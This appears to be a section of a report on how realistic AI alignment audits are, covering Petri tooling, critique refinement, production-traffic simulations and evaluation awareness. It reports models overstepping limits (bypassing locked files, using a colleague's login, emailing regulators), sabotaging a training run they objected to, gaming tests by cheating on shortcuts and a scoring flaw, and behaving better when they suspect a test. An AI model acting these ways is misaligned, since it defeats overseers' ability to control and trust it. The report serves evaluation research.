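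The increase from 4.6% to 32.8% is still good evidence of improvement, because the same judge assessed both sets of audits. The 32.8% itself is much weaker evidence of how realistic the audits are, because a stronger judge, or the same one with a different prompt, might have spotted nearly all of them.

### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist and colleagues also developed critique refinement, which uses extra computing time to improve each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts a message or tool result, a second copy of the target model criticises it and suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. The copy then keeps whichever version it judges more realistic. In the main experiments, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and a knockout tournament selected one of the four results.

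| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The gains are large in relative terms, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out more than nine audits in ten. The same model also guided the revisions and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from fitting the audits to what that model rates as realistic. Theis warns about this kind of optimisation pressure. A target could also deliberately give bad advice, since it is helping to design its own test, but Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

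The method's main drawback is that audits drift from their seeds. For GPT-5.5, the score for how well the audit followed its seed, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The drop was caused by GPT-5.5's advice. Only about 9% of its critiques took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

A realism constraint can remove the conditions that trigger concerning behaviour, as the fall in GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour shows. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it found documented wrongdoing, received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach anyone else. The refined audits never combined these conditions, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through internal channels instead. The combination may be rare, but an employer could give such an order. A tester who ran only the refined audits would not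 have learned how GPT-5.5 responds to the combination.

The Claude models showed the opposite pattern. They refused requests with an openly harmful purpose in standard audits, but in the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 in particular went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work and built up gradually.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to run longer audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30 and permission to roll back. The worst behaviour in these audits was more concerning than in the refined audits, but the transcripts were less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and they recommend critique refinement if the tester is worried that the target is gaming the test.

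### Petri 3.0 and real coding software

Coding agents run inside a scaffold, the software that supplies their instructions and tools. Petri's auditor originally had to imitate the scaffold. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that Petri 3.0 would have an add-on called Dish, which runs the target inside its real scaffold. Petri 3.0 also separates the auditor and target so that testers can modify each independently, and connects to Bloom, a tool for studying a single behaviour in depth. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company.

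In Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the target receives the scaffold's own system prompt and tool definitions, while the auditor intercepts most tool calls and invents the results. In coding audits, Dish raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Combining Dish with critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Dish alone did not reduce how often targets mentioned being tested.

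They also used it to recreate ordinary coding sessions, each starting from the first message of a real session. Even then, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Because the task, scaffold and opening message were all real, the remaining clues in the Dish version must lie mostly in the auditor's later messages and invented tool results.

### When the scenario gives the test away

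Better wording barely helps if the situation is suspicious. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an experiment in which the auditor could call a model prompted with real users' messages. The audits tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With the new tool, the win rate rose from 23% to 47% for the first message alone but did not improve for whole audits.

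The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts instead of 21%, but still often pointed to the harmful subject matter and to a story that developed too neatly. A real person in a crisis rarely explains their situation in order, with each message raising the stakes. A sequence of messages can look unrealistic even when each message looks real, as with the batches of images that Theis discusses.

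A better auditor could fix an overly neat storyline, but the harmful subject is harder to change because it is often the reason for the audit. Kissane and colleagues found this with the shutdown scenario, which had a win rate near 0% even with real system prompts and tools. Rewriting the seed raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the new seed raised it only to 19.3%. A tester who kept only scenarios with a win rate of at least 25% would keep the reward hacking tests and discard the shutdown test.

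Such a filter would also reject real conversations. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. Thresholds for text attacks were based on human judgements of meaning, but this filter relies on a model that tends to treat harmful requests as signs of a test.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, separated the effects of staging and subject matter more cleanly in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They built an imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri and used it to recreate ordinary tasks from the institute's own work. When they asked models to pick the recreated version from a pair, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But when the same software staged opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, the models could reliably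 identify the tests, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive.

Even perfectly realistic tests may not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested, because the suspicion can be correct. Suppose a particular shutdown dilemma arises 100 times in real use, while researchers stage it 10,000 times. A model that assumes the dilemma is a test will be right 99% of the time.

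Souly and colleagues point out that this doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. If the model would be equally suspicious of the real dilemma, then w equals v and the audit predicts its behaviour correctly. Testers should therefore compare a staged shutdown with a real shutdown, not with an ordinary request such as help with a spreadsheet. For many of the most serious risks, there are no real transcripts to compare against because nobody has yet put models in those positions.

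### Tests built from production traffic

Testers can avoid much of the artificial setup by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has a new model write that reply instead. The company uses the share of bad replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release.

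Across several releases and 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, the median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. Petri's scores cannot give such rates because they depend on how many seeds invite each behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. In importance sampling terms, nobody knows the real probability p of the situations the auditor invents, so the weights cannot be calculated.

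The simulated conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. Tool use is harder to simulate, because a new reply may require files or web pages that have since changed. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls. This raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%.

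Like a driving log, a record of past conversations may lack rare events. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it still uses adversarial tests for rare dangers. Past conversations may also lack the tasks that people will give a more capable model.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, combine the two approaches. They cut off a real coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it towards a chosen temptation. In one scenario, the file the target needs to edit is locked. Their judge gave these audits a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they came from and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. The 43% is a useful baseline for how this judge scores genuine material. The judge was a small model, though, and a stronger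 one might have detected where the auditor took over.

Three models got around the file lock in 87% to 94% of audits. After the researchers added an explicit rule against doing so, two of them stopped entirely, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still did it in 13% of audits.

In another scenario, the target could finish its task by using a colleague's login details, which it did in only 1% to 6% of audits. Lim and Neo found that in some runs the target never came across the details, and they accept this as a consequence of not forcing the opportunity on it. Testers could partly correct for this by reporting both how often the target finds the details and how often it misuses them. If a target finds the details in 20 audits out of 100 and misuses them in 3, it misuses them in 15% of the audits where it had the chance. The same correction would help with the opportunities that targets missed in Petri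 2.0.

### How often models now recognise a test

In late 2025, the UK institute found that models differed widely in how often they mentioned that its sabotage scenarios might be tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never did, but the testers could not see its full reasoning. They found no confirmed sabotage by any model, but this is only weak evidence of how the models would behave in a real laboratory, because they could identify the scenarios as tests when asked.

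Models' awareness of being tested has generally risen since then. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, reports significantly higher spoken awareness than in earlier models. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that the models do not always express this awareness in words. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within months.

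The most recent figures, from November 2026, come from Anthropic's use of interpretability tools to examine models' internal activity for evaluation awareness that affected a choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are not comparable with the UK institute's, which are based only on what models wrote.

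The system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for this. The criticism is fair because, although the 43% gives a rough idea of w in the formula above, a reader cannot tell which way to correct the audit results without b − a. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) advises readers to weigh the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, but it also leaves them to decide how much to discount a clean result.

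### Whether realism changes behaviour

Some experiments have found that realism has little effect on the target's behaviour. When Kissane and colleagues made their audits more realistic, reward hacking stayed about the same, although their judge could still identify two thirds of them as audits. They acknowledge that this improvement would have been too small to matter if a target changes its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

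Suspecting a test doesn't always stop a model from misbehaving either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a fictional training run that the models had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the run in 7 of the 12 audits (58%) in which it mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 (50%) in which it did not. These samples are too small to rule out a large effect of suspicion in either direction.

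Other results suggest that some audits are too pessimistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, an auditing system for Gemini agents, in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests.

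The gap may be due to models mistaking the purpose of the tests, since it was largest for those that most often named the wrong one. For example, a model that mistakes a locked file for a test of persistence might try harder to get past the lock. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose substantially improved their performance, and telling them a wrong one substantially worsened it.

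The clearest evidence that awareness of being tested can hide failures comes from Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a planted shortcut, and it cheated 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated at rates of 57% and 53%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line also hints at the purpose of the test, and Fable 5.2 is a newer model.

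Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the other tasks with planted shortcuts, and peralice at first thought that Anthropic might have solved the problem. But Fable 5.2 then exploited a scoring flaw that nobody had planted, in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark. Although this is one task in a quick and tentative study, a tester who had used only the planted shortcuts would have concluded that the model was much more honest than it was.
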